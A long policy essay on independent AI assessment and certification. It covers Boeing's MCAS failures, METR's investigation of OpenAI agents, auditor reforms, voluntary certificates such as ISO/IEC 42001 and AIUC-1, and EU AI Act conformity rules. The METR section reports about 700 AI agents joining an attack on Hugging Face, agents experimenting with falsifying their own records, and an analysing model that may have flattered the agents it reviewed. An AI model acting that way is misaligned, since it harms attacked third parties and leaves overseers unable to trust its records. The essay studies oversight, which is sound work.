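The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

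During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA.

In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey,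 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

PIP's outside auditors failed to investigate a warning in the records, while some of Boeing's in-house assessors knew about a danger and did not report it. Assessors who work inside a company can have better information, but they need to be able to report it without risking their careers. Working for the government does not guarantee independence either. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

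In January 2021, the US Justice Department criminally charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had been deceptive about MCAS with the FAA group responsible for pilot training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022, and a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

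Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers' employees can still act for the FAA, but the agency must approve them individually, and the law bars their managers from interfering with this work.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

METR took no fee for its investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it depended on OpenAI in other ways. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and one Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. (Le Fil IA reported three weeks, which seems to be the time from the first visit to the last.) OpenAI also provided free credits for the investigation's roughly $400,000 of AI use.

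The credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out this overlap. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading, so it may have made their behaviour look better than it was.

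OpenAI also influenced what METR could investigate. It set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in at OpenAI. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had already published, and the seventh was added at OpenAI's request. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the planned fixes would help. Before the investigation, METR had said that a full inquiry should look for the causes in training and assess the developer's planned fixes, and that this could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

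METR could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems itself. It also could not question the experimental model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and that its own researchers could not access it either. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. It provided a much broader set after METR pointed out in its draft report that the evidence was incomplete.

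To check the new set without simply trusting OpenAI, METR picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how the experimental model was trained and used. OpenAI's feedback also led METR to change the report's emphasis and tone. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

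An assessor can be under pressure without being paid, because the developer controls the next invitation. METR wrote in a footnote that it was aware that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Few assessors are so frank about such pressure, and the published report is unflattering to OpenAI. It describes about 700 agents joining the attack and successful experiments in falsifying their own records.

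A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter called for investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access that American crash investigators have. If companies would not offer this voluntarily, the commenter wanted lawmakers to consider requiring it after serious incidents.

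### Proposed remedies

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) comes closest to applying the Gujarat reforms to AI. Garcia and Siegel Singh object that AI safety claims still rely on developers' own tests or on assessors the developers choose. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, oversee them directly and assign them to audits. Developers who opt in would pay fees into the scheme, which would also help new audit firms enter the market.

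This would stop participating developers from shopping around for a lenient assessor. But if joining is voluntary, developers that expect bad results have the most reason to stay out, unless customers, insurers or the law reward those that join. The proposal's summary also does not mention re-checks or paying assessors for accuracy, which Duflo and colleagues considered important parts of their package.

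Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under public oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less expert. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so political pressure could affect which auditors it accredits and where it sends them. Assigning auditors by lottery, under published rules, would leave less room for favouritism than deciding case by case.

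Accreditation alone would not be enough. European law already required notified bodies to be independent and scientifically competent when TÜV was auditing PIP. Accreditation can still exclude people who lack the skills. The White House Accord does not provide this basic protection, because it does not specify assessors' qualifications.

Another remedy is to forbid assessors to advise the companies they assess. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited and created a board to oversee auditors. A similar rule for AI would stop IEEE assessors from helping to prepare a case and then judging it, but the assessment fee would still be a source of pressure. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt that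 rule.

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, also take financial auditing as a model. They want audit rules that a company either meets or fails, and automatic records like those from an aircraft's flight recorder. Both would make it easier for a second assessor to repeat the first one's work. They consider financial audits trustworthy except in cases of fraud, such as at the energy company Enron. That is a large exception, since fraud is when investors most need an honest auditor. Duflo and colleagues are less confident that auditors stay reliable without a regulator watching them.

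Liability gives an assessor a financial reason to be careful that does not depend on who hired it. It can also provide compensation when the maker has no money left, as with PIP. European law required notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state took on the risk. But French courts were still ruling on TÜV's liability 14 years after the fraud came to light, so a lawsuit is a slow way to correct an assessor. Small non-profit AI assessors might also struggle to buy insurance, or might respond to the risk of being sued by promising so little that their reports are useless.

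Public reports would help outsiders judge the assessor as well as the developer. At a minimum, each report could state who paid, who chose the questions, what the assessor asked for but did not get, and who could change the text. METR's report includes most of this, which makes its limits easy to discuss. A stronger rule would let a developer remove trade secrets and security details but give it no say over conclusions or tone.

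The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks and the harms that most affect people, and "do more to protect AI companies than people". Better incentives for assessors would not solve that problem, because even an assessor chosen by lottery and paid from a pool could honestly report that a developer had met a trivial requirement.

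### The cost of separating assessors from developers

The main objection to stricter separation is that AI assessors need records and interviews that only developers can provide. No outsider could have reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face without OpenAI's transcripts, and METR learned a great deal from talking to nine OpenAI researchers. If OpenAI had expected a hostile investigator with complete control over publication, it might have refused to let anyone in, and the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

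Expertise is also scarce. The people who best understand how frontier models are trained often work for the developers or used to, and a rule that excluded them all could leave assessors who are independent but easy to mislead. The FAA has used the same argument to defend delegation. In March 2019, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the certification work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

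These are good reasons to proceed carefully, but they do not justify letting developers control every part of an assessment. Gujarat kept its private auditors and made industry pay for them, but it stopped factories from choosing their auditor or bargaining over the fee. AI developers could similarly pay into a pool, with assessors assigned for several years at a time so that they have time to learn the systems. A developer could object to a particular assessor for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, but could not choose the replacement.

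Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, where assessments cost far more and the harm they prevent is harder to measure. A pilot could at least test whether assessors report more problems when the developer has no say in their next job. A second team could repeat a random sample of the assessors' tests to check their reports.

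The pressure METR described came from its need for access, so changing who pays would not remove it. A legal right to the evidence after a serious incident would address that need, because investigators would no longer have to stay on good terms with a developer to investigate it again.

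## Which voluntary certificates exist, and does anyone want them?

Outside regulated products such as aircraft and medical devices, companies can mostly choose whether to have their AI certified. A voluntary scheme with honest assessors still achieves nothing unless companies apply, and they will apply only if they expect customers, insurers or investors to reward them for being certified.

### Seven early schemes

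In 2021, Cihon and colleagues surveyed seven certification schemes and proposals. Only Elements of AI, a free Finnish course with over 500,000 sign-ups, had attracted many people. It gave a certificate to anyone who completed 90% of the exercises and scored at least 50%. None of the schemes for AI products had yet certified a product.

The researchers sorted the seven into four types and rated each type.

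| Type of scheme | Feasibility | How likely certificates are to be true | How likely the criteria are to achieve their aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies certify their own systems | High | Low | Medium |
| Third parties certify systems | Medium | High in the table, medium in the text | Medium |
| Third parties certify individuals | Medium | Low | Low |
| Third parties certify organisations | Medium | High | Medium |

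These ratings are judgements, and the paper rates third-party certification of systems inconsistently. "Medium" fits its reasoning better, because it warns that both assessment and enforcement can fall short and that methods for verifying fairness and safety were still immature. Certificates for organisations scored higher because auditors and companies already had long experience with audits of organisations. Certificates for individuals scored lowest because knowledge of AI methods goes out of date quickly and exams can't readily test whether an engineer will act well.

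Malta's government opened its scheme in summer 2020 with much of what the researchers recommended, including a dedicated regulator, accredited auditors, and certificates that each covered one system in one use. The scheme required most applicants to add a software "harness" to control what happens when the system fails in specified ways, and a "forensic node" to log its activity on a machine in Malta. It relied on buyers to create demand. By the time of the survey, nobody had applied. The extra software cost money, and a company selling across Europe had little reason to pay for a mark that few of its customers would recognise.

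Australia's "Turing Certification" never got past the proposal stage. Alan Finkel, then the country's Chief Scientist, proposed it in 2018, partly on the model of Fairtrade. Assessors would have examined a company and its low-risk products together. The last public discussion the researchers could find was from 2019, and nobody had written the criteria by then. In 2024, the Australian government instead published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which offers companies guidance but no certificate.

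The Danish label reached the market in 2021 as the D-mærket, or "D-seal". It covers a company's data security and its responsible use of data, and AI is only one part of it, so a company could want the label for reasons unrelated to AI. Cihon and colleagues had worried that a single organisation, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out the audits. The IEEE's programme, also in their survey, became CertifAIEd.

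### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. The certifier DQS explains that it has the same ten-clause layout as ISO's other management standards, with an annex of controls specific to AI. The essay-marking company would have to adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible for it, and assess the risks to its business and the effects of its program on pupils. It would then choose from the annex's 38 controls and justify any it left out. It would also have to audit itself and have its managers review the results.

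The standard sets no minimum for accuracy or fairness. If the company found that its program gave dialect speakers four fewer marks, it could decide that the gap was acceptable, record its reasons and still conform.

The certifier's audit has two stages. Auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and sample records to find out whether people follow the procedures. The company must correct any major failing before it can receive the certificate, and someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant it. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full one before renewal. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

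Certifiers of every kind of management system follow a general ISO standard. According to ISO, the extra requirements for AI in ISO/IEC 42006 cover auditors' competence and impartiality, how long an audit must take, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. The audit firm Sensiba says the main American accreditation body approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024. ISO published the extra requirements ten months later. Certifiers have since sought approval in several countries, and BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced in March that it held American, British and Dutch accreditation.

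Better auditors make the certificate more reliable, but they do not change what it certifies. AWS's certificate covers four services, one of which, Amazon Bedrock, gives customers access to models from many developers. An auditor can establish that AWS follows its procedures in running Bedrock, but a customer learns almost nothing from this about whether a particular model on it will invent facts or help a criminal. AWS can also add a new model between audits under the same certificate. Customers learn mostly about Potemkin attributes, such as whether anybody assessed the risks before release.

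### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks, such as answering customers and issuing refunds, with some independence. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that standards and insurance belong together because insurers track what goes wrong and can insist on precautions.

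Applicants first choose which agents to submit, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC's staff then look for gaps between the applicant's safeguards and the standard and help close them. AIUC attacks the agent with technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside firm such as Schellman audits the company's controls. The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists certified companies in its public registry. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter.

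KPMG's American firm obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, an AI program it developed. KPMG (2026) reports that the program went through more than 900 tests, including *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads, and attempts to make it state falsehoods. These tests make AIUC-1 more informative about a product than ISO/IEC 42001.

If the tests were independent and a fair sample of real use, passing all 900 would show with 95% confidence only that the agent fails less than about once in 300 uses. An agent that handles 3,000 requests a day could still fail up to ten times a day. Quarterly testing is much more frequent than a yearly audit, but a company that updates its agent every week will release about a dozen versions between tests.

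AIUC also has more roles than an independent assessor should. It maintains the standard, helps applicants meet it, tests the agents, issues the certificates and has a business insuring the agents. Its founders answer that the insurance keeps them honest, since they would lose money on a certified agent that caused harm.

The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC earns $30,000 for certifying an agent with a 5% yearly chance of causing a $2 million insured loss. If AIUC bore the whole loss, the certificate would cost it an average of $100,000 a year, so issuing it would lose money. If other insurers bore 90%, that cost would fall to $10,000, and a careless certificate would be profitable in its first year. Insurance also gives no incentive to prevent harm that nobody claims for. A pupil who gets an unfairly low mark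 from an essay-marking program, for example, is unlikely to file a claim.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, is an early example of the link between certification and insurance. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the company credits the certification with allowing "leading insurers" to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time. Customers run over three million voice agents on its platform for different purposes, so a business that uses one should ask how closely its agent resembles those that AIUC tested.

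AIUC has since partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, which has more experience of independent assessment. The AICPA owns the criteria for SOC 2, an examination in which a licensed accountant reports on the controls over a company's information systems. In October 2026, the two announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests, according to Desai, whose firm sells such assessments (2026, *Schellman CEO*). The Journal of Accountancy expects it to leave its pilot phase in early 2027.

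| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | How an organisation manages its AI | Chosen AI agents and the controls around them | Controls over information systems |
| Assessor | A certifier, often accredited | AIUC for the tests, an outside firm for the controls | A licensed accountant |
| Does the assessor test how the AI behaves? | No | Yes, every quarter | No |
| Result | A three-year certificate with yearly checks | A certificate | A report with the accountant's opinion |

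Unlike AIUC, accountants have rules on independence and a licence they can lose. Those rules do not guarantee good work, and the accusations in the Delve case extended to its customers' auditors. SOC 2 is also changing. The AICPA was consulting on new criteria in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

### How many companies hold a certificate?

ISO's yearly survey is the usual source for counts of certificates, but its 2024 edition gives no count for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports that the survey covers 16 standards, with 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, 676,232 for ISO 14001, 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) and only 26 for one other standard. The AI standard's absence does not mean that nobody held a certificate, since AWS already had one.

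Changes in even the large totals may not reflect demand. The reported number of ISO 9001 certificates rose by 76% in 2024, from 837,978 in 2023. Demand for a quality certificate that has existed for decades is unlikely to have grown that fast. The count probably rose because certifiers missing from the 2023 figures, many of them Chinese, reported in 2024.

Most other evidence of uptake comes from companies announcing their own certificates. KPMG (2025) reported that its international organisation and its firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States held ISO/IEC 42001. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, an accounting-software company, obtained AIUC-1 in November 2026. Nearly all these companies announced that they were the first of their kind to be certified, such as the first major cloud provider, the first of the Big Four accounting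 firms or the first "agentic financial operations platform", which suggests that certificates are still rare. These companies sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments are used to asking suppliers for such documents. Consumers seem to have played little part so far.

### Do voluntary seals work?

The best-known warning comes from website privacy seals. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that carried the TRUSTe seal with several hundred thousand that did not, using independent data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Over 5% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5% of the others. The rival BBBOnline seal had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that carried it were slightly more trustworthy than average.

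A seal can be a warning sign if bad companies are more eager to get it and the assessor rejects too few of them. Suppose 2.5% of all sites are untrustworthy but 6% of applicants are, because sites with something to hide gain most from a seal. If the assessor passes 95% of the good applicants, then by the formula from the first section it must reject about 62% of the bad ones for certified sites to be as trustworthy as the average site. If it rejects fewer, the seal should make buyers more suspicious of a site.

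TRUSTe mainly compared a site's conduct with its own privacy policy, so a site could meet the criteria and still treat visitors badly. In 2014, TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped the promised yearly review in more than 1,000 cases.

Management standards have a better record. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, and similar evidence for ISO 9001. Some of these results may reflect the kind of company that applies, but other researchers have tried to account for that. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, studied over 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those certified to ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than the others, even after adjusting for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), by David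 Levine and Michael Toffel, compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and their sales and payrolls grew faster, although this does not show that their products improved.

The ISO 14001 result is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001 because the two standards work in the same way. ISO 14001 sets no limit on emissions, just as ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on errors, yet emissions fell at certified plants. Having to write down a problem, make somebody responsible for it and show an outsider the records each year probably led some managers to act. Whether certification has a similar effect in AI is still unknown. Researchers could check the effect of ISO 14001 because factories in the United States report their emissions to the government, but nobody collects equivalent figures on the harm that AI systems do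 at certified and uncertified companies.

The contrast with TRUSTe also suggests that the burden of getting certified affects who applies. A company that wants ISO 14001 has to reorganise some of its work and admit auditors, which puts off applicants who want only the logo. But a heavy burden can also keep out good applicants, especially small ones, so Cihon and colleagues advise schemes to keep assessments light.

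### What holds the assurance market back

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), counted more than 524 companies that sold AI assurance, a broad term that includes testing, auditing and certification. Together they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, or roughly £1.9 million each. Independent assessors were a relatively small part of this market. The ministry thought the total could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country overcame the barriers to adopting AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

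The ministry found four obstacles: quality, skills, access to information and the speed at which AI changes. Quality is a problem because buyers cannot easily tell a good assessor from a bad one, and it is unclear which technical standards assessors should meet, as the compliance-software company ISMS.online notes in its summary. Buyers who need help judging an AI system therefore also struggle to judge the assessor. Skills are scarce because the work requires both technical competence and knowledge of law, governance and standards.

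The large number of standards makes choosing harder. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on or related to AI, and reports that companies do not know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Each new label can make the existing ones less useful, as in the model by Harbaugh and colleagues.

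The ministry's plan relies mostly on voluntary measures. ICAEW, an accountants' institute, describes three possible models for raising the quality of assurance, along with work on skills and access to information. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), a consortium will decide what information assessors need and consider technical tools for access or government-backed guidelines. Guidelines would help when a client is willing to share information but unsure what to share, though they would do little if the client refuses.

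By June 2026, the consortium had divided up the work. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on making assurance a profession, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Certificates for individual assessors would be a natural result, although Cihon and colleagues rated that type of scheme lowest. A qualification for professional AI assessors may be worth more than a two-day course for managers, but it will need frequent renewal. The same article says that investors now require evidence of assurance, that insurers take it into account and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, has members who would benefit if this were true, and it gives no figures for how common these demands are.

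### The case for certificates in tiers

Some researchers think certificates have attracted little demand because they attest to the wrong thing. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (July 2026), Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues rated ten instruments, including laws, standards, tests and labels. None required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 "none" for both attention to impact and value as a market signal. The second rating seems too harsh, since AWS and KPMG think the certificate is worth advertising. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for digital services, scored "strong" as a market signal.

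They propose an independent certificate with several tiers. The lowest would require evidence that responsible companies already have, such as safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records. Each higher tier would require better evidence of good results in real use. The essay company might qualify for the lowest tier with its dialect tests. For the highest, it might need a controlled study showing that pupils in schools with the program learned to write better than pupils elsewhere.

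One of their models is LEED, an American rating system for green buildings. A building collects points in areas such as energy, water and materials, and can earn one of four levels without doing well on everything. This gives owners a reason to keep improving, but in a safety certificate it could let a company use good marks for transparency to make up for a dangerous weakness. The proposal guards against this with minimum requirements on risk. In 2009, the physicist John Scofield compared 35 LEED-certified office buildings with similar ordinary ones and found no evidence that the certified buildings used less energy overall.

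Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that companies cannot yet measure what the certificate would require. They reply that most of the evidence already exists and only needs standardising and checking. This is convincing for the lowest tier but much less so for the higher ones, because they also say that no mature, widely accepted measures of AI's benefits exist.

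When critics object that safety is a job for the law, supporters of voluntary certificates reply that laws set a minimum and usually arrive late, while a certificate can give buyers some information in the meantime. Laws and certificates can coexist. But a voluntary certificate does not bind companies that choose not to take part. Cihon and colleagues summarise research that found higher compliance under mandatory schemes, though voluntary ones sometimes achieve more for their cost.

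The third objection is that buyers may not care. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital investors that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. These investors might welcome a certificate they could trust, though a survey answer doesn't commit them to anything. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that price, convenience and brand still drive many decisions. They propose writing the certificate into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks, and they point to SOC 2, which spread without any law requiring it because large companies began to refuse suppliers that lacked it. Those companies were protecting their own data, and they have less reason to insist on a certificate when the people at risk are somebody else's pupils, patients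 or job applicants.

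## When does European law require an outside assessor?

European law requires an outside assessor for only a few kinds of AI system. Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, but the company selling it usually does the assessment itself. An outside assessor, called a notified body, is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval before the Act existed. These rules do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

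### Which systems are high-risk?

The Act calls a company a *provider* if it develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the two conditions of the product route. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require a third party to assess the product. A program that detects bleeding in brain scans would usually qualify as a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "digital omnibus", narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

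The omnibus also moved machinery out of this part of the Act. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the separate machinery law, which would cover the warehouse robot from the section on tests and proofs. Aircraft and cars were already under their own laws.

For the second route, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The essay-marking program would be high-risk, since the European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring as an example.

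A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk and does only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people do not qualify. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, much as employers in New York decide whether the city's hiring law covers them. Unlike those employers, the provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, so authorities can find it. The omnibus kept the registration requirement but dropped the short summary of the provider's reasons from the entry.

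### A hiring tool

A program that scores CVs and shows recruiters the five best candidates is high-risk in the European Commission's examples, even if recruiters can overrule it, because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. Programs that only schedule interviews, or only check a lawyer's bar membership against an official register, are exempt.

*Article 43* (European Commission online copy), the Act's main provision on conformity assessment, assigns hiring tools to a procedure called *internal control*. The provider assesses its own system without a notified body, whether or not technical standards exist. The same applies to every listed area except biometrics, so the essay company would also assess itself.

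The procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* has three steps. The company first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the program meets the requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finally, it confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match the documentation.

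Most of these requirements leave room for judgement. Suppose the company's tests show that suitable women are 10% less likely than suitable men to reach the shortlist. The Act requires the company to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them, but it sets no maximum gap. The company could adjust the program to reduce the gap to 6%, decide that this is acceptable and start selling it without any outsider seeing either figure.

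An authority could later demand the documentation and disagree with the company's judgement. The fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. That is a much stronger deterrent than New York's daily fines. But New York requires an independent auditor and published figures, though only for a narrow test. The EU rules cover far more of the company's work and let the company make the first judgement itself.

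The legislators limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because they thought product certifiers had too little experience with these risks (Council of the EU, 2024). The Commission can extend the requirement to hiring tools and the other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available.

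### A face-recognition system, with and without standards

Suppose a company sells a system for investigating fights at football matches that compares faces in stadium camera footage with a database of known offenders. The European Commission's *Biometrics* lists a similar system as an example of high-risk *remote biometric identification*, which identifies people without their active involvement. A camera at the stadium gate that checks each person who steps up to it is not remote, so that category does not cover it, even if it uses the same software.

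For remote identification, the need for an outside assessor depends on *harmonised standards*, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. If there are none, the Commission can write *common specifications* instead.

| Situation | Who assesses the stadium system? |
|---|---|
| Harmonised standards cover all the requirements, and the company has followed them | The company or a notified body, as the company prefers |
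| No harmonised standards or common specifications exist | A notified body |
| Standards exist, but the company has followed only part of them | A notified body |
| The Commission has listed a standard with a restriction | A notified body, for the restricted part |

If a system sold to police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, a public authority carries it out instead of a notified body.

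Once a standard is published, the stadium system's provider may be able to do without an outside assessor, even though publication does not make the system less likely to identify the wrong person. One argument for this rule is that a detailed standard leaves the company less to decide, and an authority can check the company's work against it later. This argument is fair for simple measurements but weaker for judgements where the company has an interest in the answer, such as whether the test faces resemble a real crowd.

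For AI in a regulated product, the law covering that product determines whether an outside assessor is needed. If that law lets a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product, a manufacturer that adds AI keeps that option only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. If the product needs a notified body anyway, that body also checks the AI.

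### What a notified body examines

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes two examinations that a notified body would carry out for the stadium system. It would assess the company's quality management system, including how the company designs and tests its software. It would also study the system's technical file and could demand more evidence or further tests. If the notified body were not satisfied with the company's tests, it would have to run adequate tests itself.

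The body can have full access to the training and test data where its work requires it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking the system, and it must give reasons for its request. Casper and colleagues, who argued that rigorous audits need more than the ability to query a model, would presumably want that access much earlier.

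The body issues a certificate if the system passes and must give detailed reasons if it fails. If the fault is in the training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the body audits the company periodically and may test the system again. The company must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning may change without one in ways the company specified in advance. The FDA's change control plans allow similar changes to medical devices.

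These powers go well beyond reviewing documents, but the annex does not require surprise visits, which might have exposed the PIP implant fraud. Companies normally choose and pay the notified body. To limit the risks of this arrangement, the Act requires a company to declare that it has not made the same application to another body, and notified bodies must tell one another when they refuse to approve a quality system. They also may not offer consultancy that would compromise their independence, a clearer rule than the IEEE publishes for its assessors.

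The omnibus added one case in which a company cannot choose its assessor. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission assigns a notified body to do it on the Commission's behalf, and the company pays that body directly. This will probably affect few systems, because the AI Office's role excludes regulated products and most other high-risk uses need no third-party assessment.

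### What the CE mark means

After either kind of assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system, digitally if necessary. The mark is the provider's statement that the system meets the AI Act and any other EU law that requires a CE mark. In ISO's vocabulary, this is a declaration by the provider, even when a notified body has also issued a certificate.

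A buyer can tell the two routes apart by the CE mark, because a notified body's identification number follows the letters if it assessed the system. The hiring tool would have only the letters, and the stadium system would also have a number if a notified body had assessed it. The notified body's certificate for the stadium system would last at most four years, compared with five for AI in regulated products, and the body could renew the certificate after reassessing the system.

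Authorities can let a system onto the market before its assessment, but only for a limited period and for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, according to JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union’s AI Act*.

### Who writes the standards?

When a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. An authority that disagrees with this *presumption of conformity* has to show why. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, gives no such presumption because the Commission has not listed it.

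Two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the committee's members come from industry, society and academia and join through their national standards bodies.

The committee is far behind schedule. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August, according to a timeline updated in October 2026 in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The committee missed both deadlines. CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026, and the Commission listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

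EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one part of a broader suite of standards. EN 18286 would help the hiring company with the first step of internal control, but it would not let the stadium company assess itself, because self-assessment requires standards for the system's accuracy, data, human oversight and other properties.

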